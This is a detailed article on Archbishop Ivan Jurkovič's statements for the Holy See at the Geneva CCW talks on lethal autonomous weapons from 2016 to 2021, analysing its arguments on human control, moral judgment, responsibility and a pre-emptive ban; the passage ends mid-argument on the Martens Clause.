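# Ivan Jurkovič's statements on autonomous weapons for the Holy See in Geneva, 2016–2021

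## The Geneva talks, the Holy See's seat and the record of statements

Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič represented the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the United Nations in Geneva from February 2016 to June 2021. During those years, states met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. CCW discussions usually call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. Jurkovič wanted states to prohibit them before armies used them widely. Six speeches on the subject carry his name. His mission also submitted a written paper, and its delegates spoke at least three more times.

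### A treaty that moves by consensus

The CCW dates from 1980 and deals with conventional weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The Convention itself sets out general rules, such as those for joining and amending it, and leaves the prohibitions to separate protocols, such as Protocol III on incendiary weapons, Protocol IV on blinding lasers and Protocol V on explosives left behind by war. A state that joins has to accept at least two protocols and can decline the others. If the CCW ever banned autonomous weapons, it would probably do so in a new protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it.

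Before that could happen, the treaty's members, the High Contracting Parties, would have to agree to negotiate and then agree on a text. There were 125 parties in 2015, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Both decisions would require consensus. The chair puts forward a proposal, and it stands if nobody objects. Delegations can't resort to a vote, so one objection blocks the proposal, however many of them are in favour. A delegation often doesn't need to refuse outright, since hinting at an objection can usually get the wording softened first.

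At the annual meeting in November 2019, for example, Russia spoke seventeen times on the last day, when the parties had only their final report left to adopt. The count comes from *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which logs who speaks at these meetings. The chair could have closed that debate much sooner if the parties made decisions by vote. In *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, Acheson (2019) described the whole meeting as a clash between governments trying to prevent humanitarian harm and governments resisting limits on weapons.

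Autonomous weapons came onto the CCW's agenda in 2013. The parties held three informal meetings of experts, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the Fifth Review Conference, held from 12 to 16 December 2016, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group was "open-ended", meaning any party could take part, and its task was to explore possible recommendations. It could not adopt a treaty. Its reports went to the Meeting of High Contracting Parties, where a state unhappy with the direction of the work had a second chance to stop it.

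The GGE first met in November 2017, then twice in 2018 and twice in 2019. ICT4Peace (2019), a foundation that followed the talks, counted the March 2019 session as the seventh CCW meeting on the subject and the fourth of the GGE. In August 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding Guiding Principles. These formed the basis of its work in 2020, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

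States never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons during this period. The International Committee of the Red Cross had a definition, which The Catholic Register's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018) quoted in full. It covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The critical functions are selecting a target (searching for it, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (using force against it, or neutralising, damaging or destroying it). The definition includes a gun on a fixed mount that finds and shoots its own targets, but not a drone that flies itself while a human operator chooses the target and decides whether to fire.

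The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The Catholic Register accordingly called the landmine the first autonomous weapon, and CatholicPhilly's *Autonomous weapons systems threaten peace, says Vatican official* (2019) pointed to the autonomous targeting in missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome. A ban that used the Red Cross's definition without exceptions would therefore cover weapons that armies already own. This is one reason the GGE spent so much time on the question of definition.

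### An observer at the UN, a party to the treaty

Jurkovič's title was Permanent Observer. The Holy See is not a member of the United Nations and does not vote in the General Assembly, but it can sign treaties and is a full party to the CCW. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's annual meeting includes the Holy See among the High Contracting Parties and names Jurkovič, "Observateur Permanent", as the head of its delegation.

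In the text that Vatican Radio (2016) published, Jurkovič told the Review Conference in December 2016 what "we, as States parties" must strive for. The phrase was legally accurate. The Holy See was also in a stronger position than the campaign groups that spoke in the same room and wanted much the same thing, because its consent counted towards consensus like that of any military power, so in principle Jurkovič could have blocked a report.

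The Holy See had also taken on the treaty's obligations. When it ratified Protocol V, it made a declaration, dated 13 December 2005, praising the CCW as a "forward-looking living instrument" of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Mauri cites this declaration alongside similar ones that the Holy See attached to the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions and to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

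Jurkovič, a Slovenian, entered the papal diplomatic service in 1984 and served as nuncio, or papal ambassador, in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia before Geneva. Pope Francis appointed him Permanent Observer on 13 February 2016, two months before the third expert meeting, and named him nuncio to Canada on 5 June 2021.

### What Jurkovič inherited, and who worked on the file

The position was already in place when he arrived. His predecessor, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, had raised the subject on 14 November 2013, at the annual meeting where the parties were considering whether to open talks at all. In that speech, which the US bishops' conference later posted as *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (2017), Tomasi backed the proposed mandate and then spent most of his time on remotely piloted drones. (Mauri puts the parties' decision in 2014, which Tomasi's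 speech makes hard to credit.)

Tomasi addressed the first expert meeting on 13 May 2014, this time on autonomous weapons themselves. That November he raised them again as the first of three issues for the CCW, in the *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (2014). On 16 April 2015 the mission submitted a long paper on the ethical questions to the second expert meeting, under its own name rather than Tomasi's.

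Two members of the mission's staff, Father Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, worked on the subject, as did an outside academic, Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur and member of the Royal Academy of Belgium. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, edited by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, collected their work. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic body based just outside Geneva, published the volume in November 2017, the month of the first GGE session.

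The first half of the book contains Lambert's reports on armed robots and "augmented" soldiers. The second half reprints four Holy See documents: Tomasi's speech of May 2014, the mission's paper of 2015, and a working paper and a speech from April 2016. Abi Ghanem and Saldi wrote the editorial. Only the four reprinted documents are official statements to the CCW; Lambert's reports express his own views. He also spoke at the GGE in his own right, on the legal and ethical panel of 14 November 2017 and on an expert panel on 12 April 2018. Reaching Critical Will lists him under his university in both *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) and *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

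Still, these texts share some wording. In 2013 Tomasi called decisions over life and death "a heavy responsibility for a human being", and Jurkovič used the same phrase in December 2016. The editorial by Abi Ghanem and Saldi describes a machine as "a complex set of circuits" that can never become a morally responsible agent. Jurkovič used almost the same sentence when he spoke to the GGE that month. The editorial's closing warning, about leaving machines to manage fundamental questions "rigidly or randomly", reappeared in his April 2018 speech.

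This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that a small group drafted for both archbishops, or at least that each text was based on the previous one. Jurkovič's speeches are best read as the Holy See's position, and probably not as his own philosophy of war.

### The statements, by date

The 2016 texts survive in full. The only source for the speech of 13 November 2017 is Mauri, who quotes one paragraph and notes that the UN's Geneva website did not carry the text. Mauri cites copies on that website of the April and August 2018 statements, but dates the August one only to the week of the session, 27 to 31 August, and does not name the speaker. Reaching Critical Will records the Holy See speaking twice that week, on the 27th under the agenda item on describing the weapons "to promote a common understanding", and on the 31st about the draft report. The passage Mauri quotes from the August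 statement is about finding a "common understanding of LAWS", so it very likely comes from the 27th.

Jurkovič gave his speech of 22 November 2018 to the annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, as Catholic World Report's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) confirms. The mission released the speech five days later, according to The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*, and the accounts of it are press reports. *Vatican official* also identifies the meeting, but it opens by saying that he spoke to "a group of experts", which a reader could easily take for the GGE. Gomes (2018), in *Holy See urges reduction of cruelty, human suffering in conflicts*, mistakenly reports that Jurkovič asked for a stronger Protocol II on incendiary weapons, which are the subject of Protocol III.

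The speech of 26 March 2019 survives in Mauri's quotations and in CatholicPhilly's report, much of which is the reporter's own background on American drone strikes. For later meetings there are only speakers' lists. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists an unnamed man speaking for the Holy See on 20 August, during the debate on recommendations. Reaching Critical Will's list for the annual meeting that November has no speaker from the Holy See, although Jurkovič headed its delegation. *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), which covers the September 2020 session, has none either.

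| Date | Meeting | GGE? | Who spoke or submitted | Where the text survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2016 | Third informal meeting of experts (working paper) | No | The mission | In full: de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi |
| 11 April 2016 | Third informal meeting of experts | No | Jurkovič | In full: de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi |
| 12 December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | No | Jurkovič | In full: Vatican Radio |
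| 13 November 2017 | GGE, first session | Yes | Jurkovič | Only as quoted by Mauri |
| 9 April 2018 | GGE | Yes | Jurkovič | UN website, as cited by Mauri; long quotations in The Catholic Register |
| 27 August 2018 (probable date) | GGE | Yes | Holy See, speaker unnamed | UN website, as cited by Mauri |
| 31 August 2018 | GGE, on the draft report | Yes | Holy See, speaker unnamed | No text; entry in Reaching Critical Will |
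| 22 November 2018 | Meeting of High Contracting Parties | No | Jurkovič | Press reports only: Catholic World Report, Gomes, The Catholic Spirit |
| 26 March 2019 | GGE, on international humanitarian law | Yes | Jurkovič | Only in Mauri and CatholicPhilly |
| 20 August 2019 | GGE, on recommendations | Yes | Holy See, speaker unnamed | No text; entry in Reaching Critical Will |
| 13–15 November 2019 | Meeting of High Contracting Parties | No | No intervention listed | None |
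| 21–25 September 2020 | GGE | Yes | No intervention listed | None |

The last speech under Jurkovič's name came more than two years before he left Geneva. The pandemic explains part of the gap. The EEAS (2020), the European Union's diplomatic service, thanked the GGE's previous chair for keeping the work going at the height of the pandemic by asking states for written commentaries. But the pandemic does not explain the absence of a speech under his name in November 2019, when Jurkovič was on the delegation list and the parties had the Guiding Principles in front of them.

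The mission addressed the subject again on 3 August 2021, in a statement to the GGE that Catholic Review (2021) reported on. The statement is the mission's rather than Jurkovič's, because he had been nuncio to Canada for two months by then. The pope did not name a successor in Geneva until December.

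## Human judgment, control and responsibility

Jurkovič gave his first speech on autonomous weapons on 11 April 2016, presenting a working paper that his mission had submitted four days earlier. The paper defines what human control of a weapon would involve, which he did not explain in the speech. Mauri takes this definition as the Holy See's own.

### What counts as control

Delegations in Geneva often said that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", without agreeing on what the phrase meant. In the working paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, the mission wrote of "significant" control and set three conditions for it:

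- A human supervises the weapon and can switch off its autonomous mode at any time.
- Its users know everything that it might do.
- It operates inside known boundaries, and its users know which people and objects are there and what is likely to happen.

Mauri words the condition on supervision differently, as the ability to call off a particular sortie. Under this wording, a human must be able to stop an attack that has already begun. Switching off the autonomous mode returns the weapon to manual control, but possibly too late to stop that attack.

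A weapon could meet the condition on behaviour if its engineers knew every action open to it, even if they did not know which one it would take next. Lambert, the Namur professor, compared this to tossing a coin, which can land in two known ways but with an unpredictable result. A machine that can rewrite its own program could not meet the condition. The mission gave the example of a robot making repairs inside a nuclear power plant. The perimeter is clear and the robot is unarmed, but the mission still thought it dangerous because nobody could predict what it would do after reprogramming itself.

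Lambert sorted robots by asking who writes the program, who steers, who oversees the steering and who directs any learning. A human steers a "controlled" robot, as was true of most military drones when Lambert wrote. A "supervised" robot steers itself while a human watches and can step in. Nobody can step in once an "autonomous" robot is running. An "innovative" robot programs itself or learns without human direction, and it can also be supervised or autonomous. Lambert divided the supervised and autonomous types into strong and weak forms. These labels are confusing because strong supervision means more human control, while strong autonomy means less.

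| Type | Human steers? | Human can step in? | Human controls programming and learning? | Innovative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strongly supervised | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weakly supervised | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weakly autonomous | No | No | Yes | No |
| Strongly autonomous | No | No | No | Yes |

Lambert considered supervision meaningful only if it was at least strong, but he was sure only about banning innovative armed robots. That leaves out the weakly autonomous weapon, which runs a fixed program written by humans but which nobody can stop. Such a weapon fails the mission's condition on supervision, but Lambert only called the absence of supervision over a lethal system "extremely problematic".

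In its 2015 paper, under Tomasi, the mission had proposed a broader prohibition. It would cover "the conjunction of potential lethality with a possible loss of effective control", explicitly including automatic weapons that are not fully autonomous. This would seem to include a landmine, since nobody controls whom it kills once it is in the ground, but not an autonomous supply truck.

This is a better target than autonomy as such, but the mission set a very high standard of control. It called the use of a weapon whose behaviour people cannot completely control "fundamentally immoral". In the same passage, it accepted that no software comes with an absolute guarantee and that bugs, viruses and hackers threaten any complex system. Read strictly, this standard would rule out many guided weapons that nobody in Geneva was proposing to ban.

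### Two weapons

One example is a gun that defends a ship against missiles. It finds and shoots at whatever its radar identifies as a missile, while a sailor sits at a console with an off switch. The program is fixed, so the navy knows what the gun can do. On an empty stretch of sea, the crew may also know what is around them. The sailor is the weak point, because if the gun has to fire within seconds, the sailor will discover a mistake only by seeing what the gun has hit.

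Lambert warned that supervision at such speeds becomes "a posteriori observation" and that in practice the human is out of the loop. Mauri also says that machines that act faster than humans can react are not under meaningful control. The gun therefore lacks meaningful control by Mauri's wording, but it satisfies a literal reading of the working paper because the sailor can switch off the autonomous mode at any time.

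Navies that own such guns would want to know which reading applies. Mauri partly avoids the problem by limiting the argument to weapons that attack people rather than incoming missiles, but the gun could still kill the crew of an aircraft it mistook for a missile. The working paper makes no exception for weapons that target missiles.

A drone might fly over a district for hours looking for enemy fighters and revise its criteria for identifying them as it goes. Its users can't list what it might do, and they don't know who will walk into the street. If a human watches the video feed and has plenty of time to press a working abort button, the drone meets the supervision condition but still fails the other two. The supervisor can stop the drone, but has to recognise that it is about to go wrong, and the drone's learning makes that harder.

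Lambert classes it as weakly supervised and therefore innovative, and he would ban it. In August 2021, after Jurkovič had left, the mission raised a related danger when it objected to swarms of "kamikaze" mini drones, partly because of their use in cities, according to Catholic News Service's *Vatican* (2021).

A drone whose engineers train it beforehand and then freeze its software is a harder case. It no longer rewrites its own software, but nobody can predict how it will classify every figure its camera picks up. Lambert accepted statistical knowledge of a robot's behaviour, so a measured error rate might satisfy him. But that rate may not hold in streets unlike those where the drone was tested.

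### The argument from judgment

Even a well-controlled machine might be the wrong thing to decide whom to kill. The mission argued this in both papers, and Jurkovič returned to it in April 2018 and March 2019. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Applying the law to a situation requires interpretation, both of the rule and of the people and circumstances.
2. Interpretation sometimes means departing from the letter of a rule to keep its spirit.
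3. Algorithms can only apply rules, including any rules for changing their rules.
4. So an algorithm cannot make a decision that depends on interpretation, and the decision to attack a person is one of these.

The rules of distinction and proportionality both support the view that applying the law requires interpretation. Distinction requires attackers to spare civilians and fighters who have surrendered. Lambert gave the example of a fighter who is surrendering while still holding a gun, but not in a threatening way. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and there is no common unit for measuring the two. In the working paper, the mission argued that even if a machine could tell fighters from civilians, it would still fail at proportionality, which involves "unquantifiable concepts".

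The mission called the missing skill prudence, meaning, as it did for Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases, which people acquire through experience. Machines can also learn from experience, in a way, but the mission argued in the 2015 paper that nobody could determine which situations a machine should remember as a guide to later ones. This is weak as a claim about engineering, because learning systems find patterns in examples without anyone listing the relevant ones beforehand.

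Departing from the letter of the law is risky in war, because a soldier who sets a rule aside may be showing mercy or committing a crime. The Holy See clearly had mercy in mind, but Mauri points out that the law does not oblige anyone to spare a lawful target, so a machine does not break the law merely by never showing mercy. Jurkovič's wording in March 2019 was more cautious than the mission's in 2015. The mission had written of having to "transgress the letter" of rules, while he spoke of decisions that "often require an interpretation of the rules" to save their spirit.

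Programmers are most likely to attack the claim that algorithms only apply rules, because it uses "rule" in two senses. A program follows its instructions, but its behaviour need not match the letter of the Geneva Conventions. For example, engineers could build a weapon that holds fire when the law would let it shoot. Lambert replied that a machine innovates only by rules that someone has prescribed, while a person can step back and change the whole framework. To break a rule for the right reason, one has to understand what the rule means. In his view, a machine that passed every test of imitating a human would still be an imitation.

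This bases the argument on what a machine understands rather than what it does, so better performance can't refute it. Tomasi had taken that position in 2014, when he said that programming a weapon to comply with the law, "even if possible", would not be enough. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who later held Jurkovič's post, repeated it in August 2024. According to WFIN's *Holy See urges 'moratorium' on development of autonomous killing weapons*, he told the GGE that algorithms cannot replicate moral judgment "no matter how complex" they are.

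### Double effect and the vengeful soldier

In April 2018, Jurkovič gave the principle of double effect as an example of a question too subtle for a machine. Crux, a Catholic news site, explained in its report of the speech that Catholic moral teaching allows a person to pursue a good aim that has a harmful side effect if there is a proportionate reason for allowing the harm. The person must not intend the harm, even when it seems unavoidable.

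Two pilots might bomb the same munitions factory, both knowing that people in the houses next door will die. One wants to stop the production of shells and would be glad to find the houses empty, while the other wants to terrify the district. The bombs and the deaths are the same, but only the first pilot can appeal to double effect.

A machine could compare expected deaths with expected advantage if someone supplied the figures, but it could not supply the intention. The mission wrote in the 2015 paper that information technology cannot easily capture intention. Jurkovič's conclusion that a machine "would be ineffective" here repeats that paper almost word for word.

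A bomb has no intentions either, and we judge the pilot who drops it. We could likewise judge the commander who releases an autonomous weapon, if the commander decided enough about the attack. If the weapon can attack only one factory in the next hour, the commander's intention covers the attack. If it roams for a week choosing its own targets, the commander has not weighed any particular harm against any particular gain. Double effect is therefore a good reason to insist on the Holy See mission's conditions for control, but not to object to a weapon that meets them.

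Some engineers argue that the comparison with humans favors machines, because soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and a machine has no comrades to avenge. Lambert cites the roboticist Ron Arkin's view that a properly programmed machine would not retaliate against civilians, and concedes that this may be true in some cases.

The mission replied in 2015 that soldiers seriously trained in the law and in human values can reduce the barbarity of war. It said they can respond to another person's suffering, whereas armed machines are "like psychopaths". It drew on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face awakens moral responsibility. Lambert added that a trained soldier may act as a "fuse" that cuts off violence. Jurkovič told the GGE in April 2018 that the idea of war by machines conceals "a dangerous lack of confidence in the human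 person".

The mission's reply does not answer the engineers, who are comparing how often soldiers and machines would break the law. The mission offered no figures, only the point that good soldiers can do better. Its reply shows that replacing soldiers would lose something, but that loss might be worth accepting if machines killed far fewer civilians. Lambert's distinction between a machine that advises and one that imposes a decision suggests a better answer. A machine could warn a soldier against an unlawful shot, or even block it, and leave the decision to kill with the soldier.

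### The argument from responsibility

The Holy See's argument about responsibility starts from the claim that only persons can answer for what they do, and it would apply even if machines judged well. The Holy See argues that autonomous weapons make it harder to establish who is responsible, and that people who expect to escape blame will use force more readily.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status in civil law, as "electronic persons" who would make good any damage they caused. Jurkovič opposed the idea at the GGE that November. Mauri quotes him as saying that it would be dangerous to consider an "electronic personality" for a robot, civilian or military. He added that, for a machine, a human being is only "a set of numbers among others".

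Companies are legal persons too, though nobody thinks they have consciences. But people run companies, and courts can often hold those people liable. Lambert feared that a robot's legal personality would hide the people behind it. In its statement to the same session, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the ICRC also urged states to focus on human obligations and responsibilities.

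In March 2019, Jurkovič said that legal systems rest on recognising the human person as someone whom a court can punish and require to make redress, and that this responsibility comes from being free and rational. McIntyre, reporting for Catholic News Service, quoted him as saying that removing human agency was therefore a problem for "the foundation of law, including international humanitarian law".

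In 2015 the mission explained how autonomous weapons blur responsibility. If a weapon under human control kills civilians, people naturally look to whoever was controlling it, but the owners of an autonomous weapon can blame a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications. Lambert expected expert reports and long trials, and thought that networks of connected machines would make it even harder to identify the individuals responsible. In April 2018 Jurkovič called for "traceability of the use of force", with accurate identification of those responsible. Without it, he said, there would be a "total lack of accountability", which could progressively encourage war. The mission had warned that commanders who could blame a malfunction might take less care to avoid civilian deaths.

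"Total" is an overstatement, because courts can still pursue the commander who deployed the weapon or the company that made it. The mission itself accepted in 2015 that final responsibility lies with the authority that puts the machine into action, and quoted a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another is treated as having acted himself. Under that maxim, a commander can't use the weapon as an excuse, but there is also no gap in responsibility in principle. The difficulty is proving who is responsible, which states could address without a ban by requiring weapons to keep records and commanders to sign for each deployment.

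The maxim is less useful when a weapon does something nobody foresaw. If a commander sends it against a tank column and it attacks a bus, the commander has not obviously chosen that attack, and a court that requires proof of intent may acquit. The court could still blame the commander for releasing such a weapon. Lambert compared this to using poorly trained troops, which he also considered irresponsible. The responsibility argument is strongest against weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict. When a weapon is predictable and the chain of command is clear, the argument mostly supports better rules on evidence and liability.

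### A lawful target

Mauri, who took part in the Holy See's delegation to the GGE but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines a case without any of these failures, in which an autonomous weapon attacks an enemy combatant who is a lawful target. The attack follows the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and there is no doubt about who is responsible for using the weapon.

The responsibility argument gives no reason to object to this particular killing, because someone is accountable for the attack and it involved no violation. The fear that such weapons make force too easy to use is still a reason not to have them, but it does not make this death wrong.

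The judgment argument still applies in part. The machine applied the law correctly, so predictions that it would fail to do so are irrelevant. But the objection remains that a person should have decided whether to kill this combatant, and nobody did. A soldier might have looked at him and held fire, even though the law did not require it. Mauri concludes that removing any meaningful human presence from an attack offends against humanity, regardless of who is accountable. Mauri uses the Martens Clause to give this moral claim legal force, but admits that states have never banned a weapon on that basis alone.

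Lambert objected to killing by robot because the attackers had removed human decision from their own action. He denied that death by robot is less worthy than death at human hands, and thought a low-level napalm attack just as disrespectful of human dignity.

Artillery is a problem for either version of the objection. A gunner who shells a trench also kills people he has never seen or considered individually. If choosing the place and time is sufficient judgment, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench for ten minutes has made much the same choice. The objection is far stronger when the commander lets the weapon determine who dies, where and when.

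## The case for a ban before the weapons spread

On 11 April 2016, Jurkovič gave a reason, separate from the moral objections, to ban autonomous weapons before armies had used them widely. He argued that states usually act too late. He told the experts that states had mostly restricted weapons after "grave human tragedies", and gave nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines as examples. He said that only prevention could end the race between more destructive weapons and attempts to defend humanitarian law.

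### What the Holy See asked for

In that speech, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, Jurkovič asked for collective action to "prohibit the development and use" of LAWS. Near the end, he asked states only to be "cautious about the research and development" of these weapons, and then called on the CCW to make "a courageous decision" and prohibit them.

These are different requests. A ban on use would let a state design, build and store the weapons but not use them. A ban on development would stop the state earlier, but someone would have to decide when work on navigation or image recognition becomes work on a weapon. A moratorium would pause development or use, perhaps while states negotiate. A rule requiring human control would let armies keep autonomous functions under conditions such as those in the mission's working paper.

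At the Review Conference on 12 December 2016, Jurkovič called "prevention and prohibition" the best option, according to the text Vatican Radio published. His smaller, immediate request was for the parties to set up the GGE, which he called "the least that the CCW can do", and to give it enough time and resources for "honest negotiations". The parties set up the group, but only to explore recommendations.

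In November 2018, after the GGE had met three times, Jurkovič told the annual meeting that the parties should make "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", according to Catholic World Report. He had used the same wording in April 2016, without "and enlightened". He also said that the proposals before the parties shared a need to keep the human person "at the heart of decisions" to use force, The Catholic Spirit reported.

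Press reports date the speech to 22 November and describe it as also covering incendiary and explosive weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018) lists two Holy See statements, one in the general debate on 21 November and one on the GGE's report on 22 November, so the reporters may have drawn on both.

| Statement | Ban on development? | Ban on use? | Moratorium? | Human control? |
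|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission's paper, April 2015 | Envisaged, including research | Yes | No | Yes, "absolute human supervision" |
| Jurkovič, April 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | No separate rule |
| Jurkovič, December 2016 | Not specified | Implied by "prohibition" | No | No separate rule |
| Jurkovič, November 2018 | Not specified | Implied by "prohibiting" | None reported | Named as common ground |

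The call for a moratorium came later, from Archbishop Balestrero (National Catholic Register, *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*, 2024).

If LAWS are weapons that nobody controls, banning their use has the same effect as requiring control over every weapon. Under either rule, a state could still build such a weapon and keep it ready, which a ban on development would rule out. Jurkovič's reported wording after 2016 leaves open whether he still wanted to prevent that.

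The parties did not take his advice. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, in a paper that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the 2018 submissions. The November meeting instead asked the GGE to meet for seven days in 2019. SIPRI reports that the plan had been for ten days until Russia insisted on fewer.

### Easier wars and faster arms races

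Jurkovič warned in April 2016 that autonomous weapons were turning into "a progressive incitement to war". Tomasi had explained why two years earlier. A government that sends soldiers to fight loses political support at home when they die, which deters hasty wars. If one side has no casualties, its government loses much less support. In the 2015 paper, the mission added that the weapons are relatively cheap, and that small surveillance robots might cross a border in a tense period and provoke a counter-attack.

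This is a reason to worry about any weapon that keeps its user's soldiers out of danger. Remotely piloted drones already do so, and Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) cites them to show that armies can protect their troops without full autonomy. Autonomy makes war easier still if it changes the scale or speed of fighting. A state that no longer needs an operator for each drone could send far more of them, and Human Rights Watch feared that machines reacting to machines could make a conflict "spiral rapidly out of control". Scale and speed are better grounds for singling out autonomous weapons, but Jurkovič did not use them in either of his 2016 speeches.

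As Mauri notes, this argument concerns starting wars rather than any particular killing. It gives little reason to object to a country using autonomous weapons to defend itself when it is already being invaded.

Abi Ghanem and Saldi argued in their 2017 editorial that having robots fight robots would not spare humans, despite some people's hopes. They reasoned that belligerents look for the enemy's weak point, which is always human life, so a side that could easily bear the loss of its machines would still face attacks on its civilians.

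In its 2016 working paper, the mission argued that military technology that can improve quickly leads to an arms race, because no balance of forces lasts and each side keeps investing to get ahead or avoid falling behind. To show how quickly computing improves, it cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Tomasi had already answered the excuse that "someone else will" build the weapons if we don't. He said the inventor's advantage is temporary because others copy the technology, as they had with weapons from crossbows to drones.

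States in an arms race might each prefer a world where nobody has the weapons, but a state that suspects its rival of cheating on a ban will want its own. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a drone can attack without its operator than to count missiles, since that ability may depend on a few lines of software. Jurkovič said nothing about verification in his 2016 speeches, so his argument that states would benefit from a ban does not explain why they would comply with one.

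The mission expected richer countries to gain most. It wrote in 2015 that the weapons would deepen the division between states that had them and states that did not, make it easy to violate the airspace of poorer countries, and take money from health and education. Jurkovič mentioned the "increase of inequalities" again in November 2018. But in the 2015 paper the mission also warned that armed robots are cheap enough to reach terrorists and criminal groups, which suggests they might help the weak. Both could be true of different weapons, or of the same weapon over time if rich states have it first and others then copy it. The mission did not say which it had in mind.

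Jurkovič also argued that autonomous weapons would not work against the threats that worried governments most. In April 2016 he said that sophisticated arms do not stop people with rudimentary methods who are "ready to sacrifice their lives", and that autonomous weapons would bring only "false security". This may be right about terrorism, but it does not apply to a navy that wants to shoot down missiles. If it were true in general, governments would need little persuading to give the weapons up.

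### The precedent of blinding lasers

In 1995, before armies had used blinding lasers widely, the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Tomasi cited the protocol in 2014 as an example of acting in time. Jurkovič spoke more vaguely of what the CCW had done about "other types of weapons".

The Catholic Spirit gave the land-mine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as examples, but not as part of a quotation. The ban on blinding lasers is a much better example. The newspaper's two don't fit, because states negotiated the mine ban outside the CCW and the non-proliferation treaty is older than the CCW.

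According to Human Rights Watch, campaigners and experts at a series of Red Cross meetings argued that blinding people on purpose went against humanity and public conscience. States did not agree that the core rules of humanitarian law already prohibited the lasers, but a shared horror of them helped to produce the protocol banning them. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons faced a similar situation. Many people found the new weapons repugnant, the legal dispute might never end, and supporters were working under the same treaty and consensus rule.

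The comparison fails on the question of what to ban. Protocol IV bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these cause incidentally. Autonomy is a way of operating a weapon, and engineers could add it to almost any weapon that a computer can aim. It also leaves no distinctive injury, since a wound from an autonomous drone looks the same as one inflicted by a pilot, whereas a doctor may be able to recognise a laser burn to the eye.

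States also gave up much less in 1995. Human Rights Watch lists the benefits that defenders of autonomous weapons expected, including precision, speed, lower cost and the ability to keep fighting after losing contact with base. Few armies would have expected as much from a weapon for blinding soldiers. Protocol IV also prohibits only use and transfer, so it is not a precedent for the ban on development that Jurkovič requested in April 2016.

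The Church itself had set an older precedent, with a ban that did not last. Mauri recalls that the Second Lateran Council of 1139 prohibited the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, calling the archers' art "hateful to God". Knights disliked crossbows because peasants with little training could use them to shoot knights down.

### The Martens Clause

The Holy See's legal argument came late and used the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates there disagreed about how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states, which expected to be occupied, wanted them to count as combatants. Martens offered a deliberately vague compromise. In cases the treaty did not cover, people would still be protected by international law, including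 the laws of humanity and the requirements of public conscience.

Later treaties repeat the clause, and the CCW includes it in its preamble. According to Mauri, Brazil appealed to it in the talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, Sri Lanka and Ecuador in 2015, and Australia and Sierra Leone in 2016.

Mauri traces the Holy See's first use of the Martens Clause to Jurkovič's speech of 9 April 2018. Jurkovič said that a machine might accept conduct that no rule outlaws but that is "still forbidden by dictates of morality and public conscience". He did not name the clause, but Human Rights Watch (2018) did at the same session. Its *Statement ethical and moral concerns CCW meeting lethal autonomous weapons systems* asked the parties to take the clause into account and to keep the public's "basic revulsion" in mind.

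In August 2018 the Holy See's delegate also named the clause, calling it "a crucial regulating compass for our work". This presents the clause as a guide for people writing rules, which is a more modest claim than saying that autonomous weapons were already illegal. In March 2019 Jurkovič asked how such weapons could "respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", a question McIntyre quotes.

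Mauri goes further and argues that the clause can prohibit a weapon directly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The clause mentions established custom, humanity and public conscience separately. If humanity and conscience added nothing to custom and treaties, there would be no reason to mention them.
2. They therefore have legal force of their own, which takes effect when no treaty or custom deals with a weapon.
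3. What humanity requires changes over time. It once meant limiting suffering, and during the twentieth century it came to include human rights and dignity.
4. It now requires a human to deliberate over each use of lethal force against a person. Nobody wrote this down earlier because nobody could kill in any other way.
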